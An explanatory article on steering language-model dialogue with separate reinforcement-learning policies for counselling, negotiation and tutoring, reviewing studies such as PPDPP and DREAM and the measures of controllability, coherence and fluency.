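# Steering a language model's dialogue with a separate reinforcement-learning policy: control, coherence and fluency

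## What a dialogue policy is and why one is attached to a language model

A dialogue policy is the part of a conversational system that decides what to do next, such as ask a question, make an offer, change the subject or say goodbye. In a hybrid system, the policy is a small neural network that learns by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. A separate language model then writes the sentence. Researchers have built such systems mostly for counselling, negotiation, emotional support and tutoring, where at least one party wants the conversation to reach a particular outcome.

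In an invented exchange, a smoker tells a counselling agent, "I know I should stop, but ten minutes on the balcony with a cigarette is the only quiet I get all day." An unconstrained language model, which has a task prompt but no outside instruction about the next step, might respond with sensible advice that probably comes too early: "That sounds stressful. Nicotine patches or a short walk can help. Shall we draw up a plan for this week?"

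In the second version, a policy first picks "complex reflection" based on the conversation. *MIThinker* (2026) defines this as a reply that shows a deeper grasp of the client's view and adds substantial meaning to what the client said. The same language model receives the choice as an instruction and writes, "Those ten minutes are the only part of the day that belongs to you, and you wish they didn't have to cost you your health." This doesn't solve the problem yet, but it leaves room for the smoker to argue for quitting, which is the aim of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. Counsellors call such arguments "change talk" and arguments for carrying on as before "sustain talk".

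### States, moves and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats a conversation as a series of decisions. The state is the information available at each decision, such as the last few turns and a record of earlier moves, and the action is the choice made. The policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The reward is a number that the designers compute from what happens. In a conversation about quitting smoking, it might be 1 if the user names a date for quitting and 0 otherwise. An episode is one whole conversation. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the user as the environment. During training, the user is often simulated, usually by another language model with a role to play.

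The policy π should make the expected discounted reward over the whole conversation as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after successive turns, E is the average over many conversations, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts about a third as much if it comes ten turns later, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

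Many algorithms work with the value of a single choice. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

This is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action a′, averaged over the states s′ that the user's answer may lead to. Suppose that reflecting at this point leads three in ten smokers to name a date, and advising leads one in ten to do so. If nothing else earns a reward and there is no discounting, the two values are 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy should reflect. The equation assumes that the state contains everything in the past that affects the future, which makes the model a Markov decision process. A short summary of a conversation always leaves some of this out, so much of the designer's work is choosing what to keep.

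A move, or dialogue act, is the purpose of one utterance, and the policy normally chooses it from a fixed list. Moves can carry details, such as the type of food and part of town in an "inform" act described by Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*. A phase is a longer stretch of conversation with its own sub-goal, such as building rapport or making a plan, and it may take many moves. Without a policy, designers have to put the order of phases into the prompt. For example, the prompt for the smoking counsellor MIBot v6.3A, in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), warns against rushing into planning and requires the client's permission before planning starts.

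### Why a good writer may be a poor planner

Designers of hybrid systems argue that a language model can write excellent replies and still steer a conversation badly, because of what its training rewards. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) explain in *CollabLLM* that fine-tuning usually scores each reply by itself, and high scores at every turn need not add up to a good conversation. In their example, a user wants an engaging article. The model drafts an introduction and later a conclusion, each helpful in isolation, but the two may not fit together. Asking about tone would have served the user better. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* that models learn to follow users' instructions passively. Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune (2026) note in *DREAM* that models often respond to the latest prompt and the overall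 aim but lose track of the sub-goals in between.

Bargaining and counselling are hard for such a system because a useful move may bring no immediate benefit. A buyer may do well to open with an offer that the seller will certainly refuse, and a counsellor may spend several turns building rapport without visible progress. In the terms above, the complaint is that the language model behaves as if γ were close to zero.

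That argument supports looking ahead, which doesn't require a separate component. Wu and colleagues retrained the language model itself, using rewards they estimated by simulating the next few turns. The reasons to use a separate policy are that a small network takes fewer resources to train than a large model and that an engineer can inspect or overrule its choices.

The evidence for the premise is mixed. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (2024) found that GPT-4 offered problem-solving 31.9% more often than the average human therapist, and that most of the models it covered asked fewer questions about experiences and emotions. Both are marks of low-quality therapy. But the same models also reflected more than the average therapist, which is a mark of good therapy. These models are now several generations old.

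It is doubtful that such models are "passive". *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) tested three small open models with clients voicing sustain talk, meaning arguments against change. The models gave in to the client in only 3 to 8.5% of their replies, but pushed, lectured or gave advice in 24 to 60%. The sampling method brought out more failures than usual, but the failures were mostly of the second kind. A policy for such a model would have to restrain it more often than prompt it to act.

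Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, left two models unchanged and altered only the form of the conversation. The model made each utterance as a tool call, received the other party's answer as the tool's result, and kept its earlier reasoning. On a scale where 1 means that the buyer got its target price, the average bargaining result rose from 0.51 to 0.73 for one model and from 0.38 to 0.51 for the other. Some of the poor planning therefore comes from the ordinary chat format, and a policy's better result in that format does not show that the model cannot plan.

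### From rules to learned policies

In early dialogue managers, engineers wrote rules for what the system should do in each situation. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, give two reasons to learn the policy from data instead: such rules are laborious to write, and speech recognisers make errors. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert had already treated dialogue design as an optimisation problem, and a dialogue system as a Markov decision process, in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000). Soon afterwards, Singh and colleagues applied the idea to NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. In each of 42 situations, the system chose either between an open and a more directive question, or between confirming what it had heard and moving on, which made 2⁴² possible policies. The team collected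 311 calls in which the system chose at random, counted what followed each choice, and computed the best policy from the counts. With new callers, the share of calls that ended in exactly the right database query rose from 52% to 64%, just short of conventional statistical significance, while callers' opinions of the service hardly changed. Because the system's sentences were templates, learning could change their order but not their wording.

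Neural networks that composed their own sentences removed the need for templates, but it was hard to keep their language human during reinforcement learning. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained a network to imitate people dividing books, hats and balls between them. It wrote fluently but compromised too readily, and when they applied reinforcement learning to the whole network, its output drifted away from human language. Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, used two networks. One picks one of seven dialogue acts, such as a question on the current topic or a statement that opens a new one, and the other writes a reply from that act and the last two utterances. Both were first trained on nine million dialogues from a Chinese web forum. The team then fixed the generating network and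 used reinforcement learning to change only the choice of acts, partly to save time and partly to keep the output close to human language. The reward for an act was 0.67 times the expected length of the conversation in turns plus 0.33 times the expected relevance of the replies, both estimated from ten simulated continuations. If the relevance score runs from 0 to 1, as such scores usually do, one extra turn adds more to the reward than relevance ever can.

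### Five qualities and how to measure them

Controllability is how reliably the text carries out the move or phase that the policy chose. Researchers usually have people or a classifier label the utterances and count how often the label matches the choice. The score can't be more reliable than the labels. In Xu and colleagues' study, three annotators agreed only moderately on the seven acts (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the classifier labeled 70.1% of test utterances correctly.

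Predictability, a separate property, is how well an engineer can tell beforehand what the system will do. A policy that chooses its moves at random is hard to predict even if the language model executes each one faithfully. NJFun's learned policy is easy to inspect because it fits in a table of 42 rows. For larger systems, the practical test is to run the same cases several times and report how much the results vary, although a steady average over hundreds of conversations doesn't help much in predicting the next one.

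Coherence and fluency are easy to confuse because human raters often judge them together. Coherence is how well an utterance fits what came before and where the conversation is heading. Fluency is how natural and well formed the text is, regardless of whether it serves the goal. Raters can score coherence as appropriateness, or as sensibleness together with specificity. Specificity is needed too because, as Deriu and colleagues point out, "I don't know" makes sense as a reply to almost anything. Automatic checks for coherence include models that score how relevant a reply is to its context.

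Researchers judge fluency by ratings, counts of repeated phrases, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the words that people wrote. Reinforcement learning raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.86 in an experiment by Lewis and colleagues, who warn that the rise may partly reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse language.

Adaptability is how well the system copes with users and turns of conversation that its designers did not foresee. Researchers usually test it with new cases, unfamiliar types of user or, best of all, real people in place of the simulated partner. An advantage measured against a simulated partner can disappear against real people. Lewis and colleagues' reinforcement-trained bargainer scored 7.1 points out of 10 against a simulated partner, compared with 5.4 for the model trained by imitation. Against people, it scored 4.3 and the imitation-trained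 model scored 4.7.

### Why task success cannot stand in for fluency

A dialogue system can reach its goal while writing poorly. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) built bots that haggled with people over second-hand goods, and trained two of them to get the best price. Reinforcement learning adjusted every word choice in one bot, but only the choice of dialogue act in the other, which then retrieved a suitable sentence from human conversations. Both scored a utility of 1.00, which means getting exactly their target price, apparently counting only the deals that closed. But three sentences made up 81.6% of everything the word-level bot wrote, and people rated it 1.7 out of 5 for reasonable human behaviour, compared with 2.8 for the act-level bot and 4.3 for human partners.

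The question people answered covers more than fluency, and the act-level bot had the advantage of borrowed sentences, so the gap does not isolate the effect of training on acts. It does show that bots with identical success on the task can have very different conversations. The price score also does not reflect how often the bots failed to reach a deal. They closed 31% and 22% of their deals.

Keeping the generator fixed does not remove the problem either. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy for longer conversations, without changing the network that wrote the sentences. Conversations with people lengthened from 5.24 to 5.58 turns. In a separate test on fixed contexts, raters found 34.1% of replies senseless, irrelevant or ungrammatical, up from 27.9%, although they also found 27.3% informative and interesting, up from 24.4%. Xu and colleagues attribute the extra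 bad replies to the policy having learned to change the subject more often.

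## Turning a chosen move into a sentence

Xu and colleagues trained their generating network to take a dialogue act as one of its inputs. An off-the-shelf language model has no such input, so designers write the policy's choice into the prompt as an instruction, a set of examples, or both. This needs no retraining, so it works even with commercial models whose parameters designers can't access. But a short label then has to convey the whole plan, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

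### One turn, step by step

The counselling agent DREAM is easy to follow through a turn because Galland and colleagues published its prompt templates. Suppose the smoker tells it, as before, that stopping would be right but that the ten minutes on the balcony are the only quiet time in the day. A speech recogniser transcribes the words but leaves out any sigh or hesitation. A language model then classifies the sentence as one of nine user moves, such as sustaining the unhealthy behaviour, sharing a feeling or sharing personal information. Its prompt contains a definition and examples of each move.

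The single label the policy receives leaves out much of the smoker's sentence, which starts as change talk, ends as sustain talk and also expresses a feeling. Counsellors' messages are often just as mixed. In *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (2022), coders could give up to three labels to each of 14,797 messages from listeners on the support site 7 Cups. They assigned 17,580 labels in total, so between 9% and 19% of the messages had more than one. The coders also disagreed about some of the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was 0.950 for open questions but only 0.585 for reflections and 0.424 for persuasion.

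DREAM's policy receives the user label, its own previous move, the turn number and an embedding of the last three utterances, which is a list of numbers that roughly captures their meaning. It then picks one of 13 moves and passes on only the move's name, which loses more information. The name is the same whether the policy narrowly preferred a reflection to a question or was nearly certain. It also doesn't specify whether to reflect the quiet, the guilt or the ten minutes, each of which would lead to a different reply.

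Finally, the language model writes the counsellor's next utterance. Its prompt describes the counsellor's role and includes background on motivational interviewing and smoking, example utterances with their moves, the conversation so far, and an instruction to write the next utterance with the chosen intent. Replies must stay under 150 characters, which leaves little room for a second move beside the chosen one. The template contains a request for "the patient's next utterance" just before the cue for the therapist's, which may be left over from the team's work on simulated patients.

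The writing model receives the smoker's own words, including details that the classifier leaves out of the labels it passes to the policy. This is probably why replies can be sensible even when the labels are crude. It also means that the classifier and the writing model may interpret the same conversation differently. The classifier labels only the user's turns, so if the writing model gives advice when it was instructed to reflect, the policy apparently chooses its next move as if the reflection had taken place.

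### How often the model carries out the move

Wagner and Ultes (2024), in *On the Controllability of Large Language Models for Dialogue Interaction*, tested only whether an unmodified model would carry out a chosen move. Instead of training a policy to choose the moves, they used those made by the human operators in MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which an operator helps people with things like hotels, trains and restaurants. The experiment covered 815 conversations with over 3,600 exchanges, and two models, GPT-3.5 and a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

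With the control signal, the prompt contained the conversation so far and an instruction built from a template. One such instruction was to phrase a response informing the user about a restaurant named Royal Spice in the north of the city. Without the signal, the prompt contained the conversation and a long data file of possible options, and the model had to choose what to do itself. Wagner and Ultes then used a classifier to assign 3,630 replies to 28 dialogue acts and counted how often the act matched the operator's. They also computed BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording overlaps with the operator's sentence.

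| Measure | Model | Without control signal | With control signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies classified as the intended act | GPT-3.5 | 35% | 58% |
| Replies classified as the intended act | Llama 3 | 23% | 45% |
| BLEU, all conversations | GPT-3.5 | 45.3 | 53.9 |
| BLEU, all conversations | Llama 3 | 10.6 | 52.7 |
| BLEU, without restaurants | Llama 3 | 24.1 | 52.3 |

Even with the signal, more than 40% of GPT-3.5's replies missed the intended act by the classifier's count. The true share is probably lower. The classifier was right about only 75% of human-written sentences, so a flawless writer would also have scored about 75%. Its recall, averaged equally over the 28 acts, was 46%, so it was much worse on some acts than on others. It also gave each reply a single act, although a MultiWOZ utterance can have several.

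The control signal carried facts as well as a dialogue act, which complicates the comparison with the unguided prompt. In one conversation, the operator had been unable to book a hotel for Tuesday. Without the signal, GPT-3.5 congratulated the user on a successful booking; with it, the model apologised and asked for other dates. The second reply is better for the user, but without the signal the model could hardly have inferred from a list of hotels that the booking had failed. Some of the gain therefore comes from telling the model what happened, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of naming the act.

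Llama 3's BLEU score was very low without the signal because its replies about restaurants were gibberish. The data file may have been too long for it. BLEU is also a poor measure of fluency here, because it scores a reply by its overlap with the operator's words, and the instruction already contained many of them. Wagner and Ultes left human ratings to future work.

DREAM's designers rely on their own earlier study for this step. In *Simulating Patient Oral Dialogues*, Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune (2024) found that a language model followed the dialogue acts in its instructions, and that this conditioning made its utterances more natural and coherent. The DREAM article cites this result to validate its generation method, and as evidence that a hybrid system can improve both control and naturalness.

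But that study tested the utterances of simulated patients. A patient told to share a negative feeling can choose almost any feeling, and a slightly odd answer does little harm. A counsellor's reflection has to fit what the client has just said. The result makes it plausible that counsellors' lines would benefit too, but the study didn't test them.

### Counselling strategies in the prompt

In *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested prompts for generating counsellors' lines. The standard prompt contained part of a counselling session and an instruction to write the therapist's next utterance. The other prompt added definitions of motivational interviewing strategies and the strategy for the next utterance, such as "affirm" or "closed question". The language model chose the strategy itself,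 but the step from label to sentence is the same as when a separate policy chooses it.

Six experts in motivational interviewing rated utterances for 100 such contexts. They found that adding the strategy guided the text and made the utterances fit the conversation and the principles of motivational interviewing better. Ratings from 55 lay people were more mixed. With Vicuna-13B, a small open model, their scores for appropriateness, coherence and empathy rose by 0.19 to 0.26 points on one dataset but only by 0.02 to 0.07 on the other. With GPT-4, all the scores fell. On the AnnoMI dataset, empathy dropped from 3.94 to 3.68 and coherence from 3.88 to 3.72, though only the fall in empathy was statistically significant.

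An outside instruction may help a model that writes poorly but make one that writes well sound somewhat less warm. Two models are too few to establish this, but if it is true, the loss of warmth matters more as language models improve.

Sun and colleagues give an example of this disagreement in which a client has cut down to about five cigarettes a day and is content with that. The standard prompt produced a reply that praised the client for finding a rhythm and encouraged them to continue. Lay raters gave it 5 for appropriateness and empathy, and experts gave it 3. With the strategies "affirm" and "closed question", the reply praised the client's thoughtfulness, then asked how they felt about their current smoking and whether they would welcome any changes. Experts gave this reply 5, while lay raters gave it 4 for appropriateness and empathy and 3 for coherence. Sun and colleagues suggest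 that lay people find strict strategies rigid, although the question moves the session forward.

The experts' judgement seems better here, because the more popular reply tells a smoker that maintaining the present level is fine. The lay raters also scored the real therapists' utterances lowest, at 2.65 to 2.93, so their ratings can't be used to measure the quality of counselling. Length may have influenced them too, since GPT-4's utterances shrank from an average length of 54.3 to 23.1 in the automatic tests on AnnoMI when the prompt included a strategy. Lay opinion still matters, because clients are lay people and may leave if they find the counsellor cold. The experts' top mark is also a slightly generous measure of control, as a question that begins "How do you feel" is usually an open one.

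Sun and colleagues also checked how often a model picked the strategy that the human therapist used next. GPT-4 did so in 50.0% of cases on AnnoMI, which gives each utterance one broad label, and in 33.6% on BiMISC, which gives it several finer ones. An utterance labelled only as a reflection in AnnoMI can be labelled as an affirmation, information and a complex reflection at once in BiMISC. Experts nevertheless rated GPT-4's choices as fitting the conversation better than the therapists' choices, so a move that differs from the recorded one is not always a mistake.

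### A fluency gap from twelve volunteers

Fluency appears much better in a chatbot for students under academic stress. Kaysar, Mazumder and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Driven Dialogue-Act–Based Dialogue Management* that people rated its fluency at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.08 for the baseline.

The chatbot leads the user through four topics based on a "vicious circle" of depression: what triggered the problem, the thoughts that followed, the feelings and physical reactions, and the change in behaviour. Each topic has its own dialogue act, and a fifth act ends the conversation. GPT-4.1 gives every act a probability and a reward, and the system picks the act with the highest product of the two. Both numbers come from the language model, so the policy isn't learned. In the example that Kaysar and colleagues print, each act's probability equals its reward (both are 0.5 for the winner),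 so multiplying them doesn't change the order.

After GPT-4.1 writes a reply for the chosen act, a tree search improves it. The system gets feedback on empathy, simplicity, naturalness, caring and engagement, generates two rewrites, scores them, and repeats this to a fixed depth. The user sees the version with the highest score.

Twelve volunteers from countries including Japan, Bangladesh and China tried both this system and the baseline. The fluency gap of 1.09 points is statistically significant (p = 0.0043), so chance is not the main concern. The main concern is that the two systems differ in more than one way. The baseline was plain GPT-4.1, and Kaysar and colleagues don't describe its prompt. The chatbot used both dialogue acts and rewriting that explicitly aims at naturalness. The team did not test either part without the other, so the rewriting alone could account for the whole gap.

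The baseline, GPT-4.1, writes grammatical, readable prose, so its fluency score of 3.08 is suspicious. The volunteers rated the chatbot higher on all six qualities, including empathy (3.92 against 2.42) and relevance (4.08 against 3.17), which suggests that their general liking for it raised their fluency ratings. Another possible cause is the limit of 45 tokens per reply, about 30 to 35 English words, which may have cut off the baseline's answers mid-sentence if it applied to the baseline too. With simulated users and a language model as judge, the fluency gap halved to 0.51 points, and the gain in naturalness was no longer significant. The result shows that a small group preferred one complete system to a bare model, not that choosing a dialogue act makes sentences more fluent.

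### How errors multiply

A turn goes entirely to plan only if the classifier reads the user correctly, the policy then makes a suitable choice, and the language model carries it out. Take some invented figures. The classifier is right 85% of the time, the policy chooses well in 80% of the cases that it receives correctly labelled, and the model carries out 90% of those choices. The chance that all three steps succeed is

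0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.612

If turns are independent of each other, the chance of ten such turns in a row is 0.612¹⁰, or about 0.7%. Better components help a great deal, but they have to be very good before a faultless conversation becomes likely:

| Success rate at each step (invented) | One turn | Ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.80 and 0.90 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.95 at all three | 86% | 21% |
| 0.99 at all three | 97% | 74% |

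This calculation is pessimistic. In the first row, about six turns in ten still go to plan, and a conversation can survive the other four. Some errors are also harmless. If the policy would choose a reflection for either of two user moves, it doesn't matter that the classifier confused them. Suppose that half of the classifier's errors are harmless in this way. The first step then effectively succeeds 92.5% of the time and the whole turn 67% of the time, though the chance of ten successful turns in a row is still below 2%. However, errors in real conversations tend to come in runs, because a wrong label stays in the record. In DREAM, the part of the policy that picks the phase uses counts of the user's earlier moves, so one false label can influence it until the conversation ends.

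Galland and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.7 for DREAM's classifier of user moves, but that number can't replace the invented 0.85, because F1 is not accuracy. For each label, F1 combines precision (how many of the utterances given that label should have it) and recall (how many of the utterances that should have it are given it). Macro F1 averages these scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

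If 90 of 100 utterances share information and 10 contain change talk, a classifier that labels everything as information is 90% accurate. But its macro F1 is only 0.47, and it misses all the change talk, which is what a counsellor most wants to hear. F1 can also be higher than accuracy. Sun and colleagues measured an accuracy of 50.0% and an F1 of 78.9% when GPT-4 predicted therapists' strategies on AnnoMI. A macro F1 of 0.7 shows that the classifier makes a fair number of errors on at least some labels. How often it misreads a user depends on which moves are common, and the harm depends on which moves it confuses. Confusing a greeting with a murmur of assent would hardly matter, but mistaking sustain talk for change talk could send the counsellor straight into planning.

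### Where the text suffers

An instruction can make the model ignore the user's question. Suppose the smoker asks whether nicotine patches are safe with blood-pressure tablets, and the policy has chosen a reflection. The model can follow the instruction and sound evasive, or answer the question and depart from the chosen move. DREAM has a user move for requests for medical information, so its policy could learn to respond to them if the classifier detects them.

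This problem has mostly been inferred by reasoning so far, but one of Wagner and Ultes' examples comes close to showing it. A user asks for a restaurant's postcode and area, and the printed instruction contains only its name and area. GPT-3.5 answered with the area and an incomplete postcode, "CB4", although it had given the full postcode without the control signal. Llama 3 gave the full postcode with the signal, so the printed instruction may be abridged. Its reply followed the instruction to inform but didn't fit the conversation, because it presented Royal Spice as another restaurant of the same name when the user had been asking about Royal Spice all along. Wagner and Ultes did not count how often such errors happened.

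The risk of repeated phrasing is also inferred rather than measured. A policy that chooses "reflection" four times in a conversation puts the same word into the prompt each time, often with the same examples, and the model may well start every reply with "It sounds like". Sun and colleagues measured a related quantity, the entropy of the wording, which is lower when words are more predictable. On AnnoMI, adding a strategy lowered it from 5.3 to 4.3 for GPT-4 but raised it from 3.8 to 4.5 for Qwen-14B. These figures describe separate utterances, and GPT-4's had also become much shorter, so they don't show whether a listener would notice repetition over a whole session. In the contented smoker example, "sounds like" appeared with and without a strategy, so the phrasing comes partly from the language model.

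There is more direct evidence that a move can fit the plan but be a poor response to what the client has just said. GPT-4's empathy scores fell, and the question to the contented smoker is a plausible example of why, since the counsellor moves on to the next topic when the client reports a success. But the drop was only about a quarter of a point, and the raters were reading someone else's session. An actual client might mind more, or might be glad to be asked.

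## Choosing the next move, turn by turn

In the experiments above, human operators or the language model itself chose the moves. Deng and colleagues instead trained a separate policy, PPDPP (Plug-and-Play Dialogue Policy Planner), to choose them. Other researchers have since used it as a baseline, so it has been tested with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5. When GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences, the policy beat the unconstrained model in bargaining, emotional support and tutoring, but with GPT-5.5 it has almost no advantage.

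### A classifier, two role-players and a judge

The policy is RoBERTa-large, a language model of about 355 million parameters that classifies text instead of writing it. It reads the conversation so far and assigns a probability to each move on a fixed list. The list has 11 moves for haggling over second-hand goods, eight for emotional support and five for teaching someone to translate an English sentence into Italian. Each move has a fixed instruction for a separate language model, which writes the next sentence. The instruction for "reflection of feelings" is that the therapist acknowledges the patient's feelings about the situation, and it is the same for every patient and situation. The instruction for a counter-offer contains no number, so the model writing the sentence sets the price.

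Training starts with imitation. The policy sees conversations between people in which annotators have labelled the moves, and it learns to predict the next one. If yₜ is the move that the person made in state sₜ, training reduces the average of

−log π(yₜ | sₜ)

which is small when the policy π gives the person's move a high probability.

In the second stage, the policy trains on simulated conversations in which two copies of GPT-3.5 play therapist and patient, and the policy chooses the therapist's moves. After each exchange, a third copy rates whether the patient feels worse, the same or better, or whether the issue has been solved. Deng and colleagues convert these ratings to −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. Because a language model's rating can vary from one attempt to the next, they sample ten and take the average. If the average reaches a threshold, the conversation ends as a success and the average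 becomes the reward. Otherwise the policy receives a reward of −0.1 and the conversation continues, up to a limit of eight turns.

Averaging ten verdicts instead of using one raised the F1 of the judge's labels against human labels from 88.2 to 93.4 in emotional support. Averaging also gives the policy a finer reward to learn from. In bargaining, a policy that learned from averaged rewards scored 0.3376 for the buyer, on a scale where 1 is the buyer's target price, compared with 0.2623 for a policy that learned from single verdicts.

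The threshold for emotional support is only 0.5, which is also the score for "feels better". Nine verdicts of "better" and one of "solved" average 0.55, so a conversation can count as a success even when nine of the ten verdicts are that the problem remains. In bargaining and tutoring the threshold is 1, so all ten verdicts must be that the two sides have a deal or that the student has translated the whole sentence correctly.

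### From a finished conversation to a better policy

At the end of a conversation, each move gets credit for everything that happened from that turn onwards. This total is the return, Rₜ, with γ discounting later rewards as before: the standard form multiplies the reward at turn t′ by γ^(t′−t). The policy-gradient method then adjusts the parameters θ of the policy:

θ ← θ + α Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

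Here aₜ is the chosen move, α is the learning rate, and ∇ log π is the direction of the small parameter change that most increases the probability of that move. A positive return makes the move more likely in similar states, and a negative return makes it less likely. Training updates only the classifier and leaves the three copies of GPT-3.5 frozen.

Suppose that a conversation reaches its goal on the fourth turn, with all ten verdicts at 1. Without discounting (γ = 1), the returns are:

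| Turn | Reward | Return from this turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the same success had come on turn eight, the first move would have earned only 0.3, so the policy learns to keep conversations short.

Suppose the policy had given its third move a probability of 0.4. The policy's classifier computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient for the chosen move's score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and multiplying by the return of 0.9 gives 0.54. The update raises that score by 0.54 times the learning rate and lowers the scores of the other moves.

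The formulas in the version that Deng and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2024 differ from the standard ones in three places. The imitation loss swaps the prediction and the human label. The policy update has a minus sign where the standard form has a plus, so taken literally it would teach the policy to avoid actions that had worked. The minus sign probably comes from writing the update in terms of the loss −Rₜ log π, whose gradient is correctly subtracted. The discount exponent for the reward at turn t′ is T − t′, where T is the last turn, instead of t′ − t. This discounts the early rewards most and leaves the last one undiscounted, although the accompanying text describes the opposite.

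The exponent makes almost no difference because γ was 0.999. In the example above, the first move's return is 0.697 with the standard exponent and 0.701 with the printed one. A wrong sign would matter a great deal, but the policies improved during training, so the program presumably used the correct one.

A more serious weakness is that the method gives credit to every move in a successful conversation. The second move in the example earns 0.8 even if it was a mistake the conversation recovered from. Only averaging over many conversations can distinguish good moves from bad ones, and training lasted for 1,000 conversations of at most eight turns each.

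### Results with GPT-3.5

Deng and colleagues tested the policy on 188 bargaining cases, 130 emotional-support cases and 113 translation exercises, all with simulated users. They compared it with an unconstrained GPT-3.5 and with several planners that rely on prompts alone. Proactive has the language model pick a move before it writes, and ProCoT has it analyse the conversation first. Ask-an-Expert asks a second model how the user feels, why, and what to do next. ICL-AIF has a second model act as a coach and give three suggestions for the whole conversation.

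For bargaining, the buyer's gain is

(deal price − seller's target) / (buyer's target − seller's target)

and a conversation without a deal counts as 0. If a mattress is listed at $150 and the buyer hopes to pay $135, a deal at $137.50 gives a gain of 0.83.

| System | Emotional support, success | Tutoring, success | Bargaining, deals closed | Bargaining, buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 0.7692 | 0.6903 | 0.3830 | 0.1588 |
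| Proactive | 0.7538 | 0.5310 | 0.5638 | 0.2489 |
| ProCoT | 0.7923 | 0.5487 | 0.5319 | 0.2486 |
| Ask-an-Expert | 0.8000 | 0.6549 | 0.4521 | 0.2608 |
| ICL-AIF | 0.8079 | 0.6106 | 0.3617 | 0.1881 |
| PPDPP, imitation only | 0.7308 | 0.7965 | 0.6649 | 0.2280 |
| PPDPP, reinforcement learning only | 0.8384 | 0.8230 | 0.6223 | 0.3354 |
| PPDPP, both stages | 0.8462 | 0.8407 | 0.6117 | 0.3376 |

The full policy had the highest success rate in emotional support and tutoring and the highest gain in bargaining. Most of this performance came from reinforcement learning, since leaving out the imitation stage reduced performance very little. The policy needs about as many language-model tokens per conversation as the unconstrained model, while Ask-an-Expert needs about four times as many and ICL-AIF about six times as many.

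The gain over the unconstrained model is 17 of 113 conversations in tutoring and 10 of 130 in emotional support. The tutoring gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The emotional support gain would not be statistically significant if the two sets of conversations were independent samples, though a test that paired the same cases might give stronger evidence. In both settings, the policy also had the advantage of being trained with the same kind of simulated user and judge used in the test.

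In one of the printed emotional-support conversations, the patient fears losing a job. The policy chose a reflection of feelings, then reassurance, then "providing suggestions". The third reply included the line "we will work together to find ways to cope" but no suggestions, so the language model had not really carried out the move. The patient answered that this was comforting and that they were ready to work on coping. The conversation ended there and was counted as a success after three turns. The unconstrained model took seven turns, mostly restating the patient's worry, before the patient said much the same thing. The policy was more efficient, but the patient still had no plan and was just as likely to lose the job.

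### When a policy is worse than none

A policy can also lower the success rate. After the imitation stage alone, PPDPP succeeded in 73.08% of emotional-support conversations, compared with 76.92% for the unconstrained model. The difference is only five conversations, which is weak evidence by itself. Tutoring provides stronger evidence, because every prompted planner there succeeded in fewer conversations than the unconstrained model, by 4 to 19 out of 113. These planners included versions of Proactive and ProCoT that turned the chosen move into a written instruction.

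Deng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to how much the cases vary. Different emotional problems call for different sequences of moves, so copying recorded conversations is of limited use. The translation exercises all have the same grammatical structure, so a policy that imitates human tutors keeps encountering the same situation. The prompted planners fell behind the unconstrained model after about three turns, apparently because they couldn't change course after a wrong decision.

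When a model is already fairly good at a task, as GPT-3.5 was at teaching Italian, an outside instruction can easily replace a sensible next step with a worse one. But in bargaining, where the unconstrained model closed only 38% of its deals, almost any advice helped.

### Better prices or more deals

In bargaining, reinforcement learning raised the buyer's gain from 0.2280 to 0.3376 but lowered the share of deals closed from 0.6649 to 0.6117 (from 125 deals to 115). This tradeoff is expected, because the reward depends on the price and sellers are less willing to deal with a buyer who holds out. The drop of ten deals is small enough to be chance, but the increase in the buyer's gain is large.

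Because a failed negotiation counts as 0, dividing the gain by the share of deals closed gives the average gain per deal:

| System | Deals closed | Gain per deal | Gain over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 38% | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| PPDPP, imitation only | 66% | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| PPDPP, both stages | 61% | 0.55 | 0.34 |

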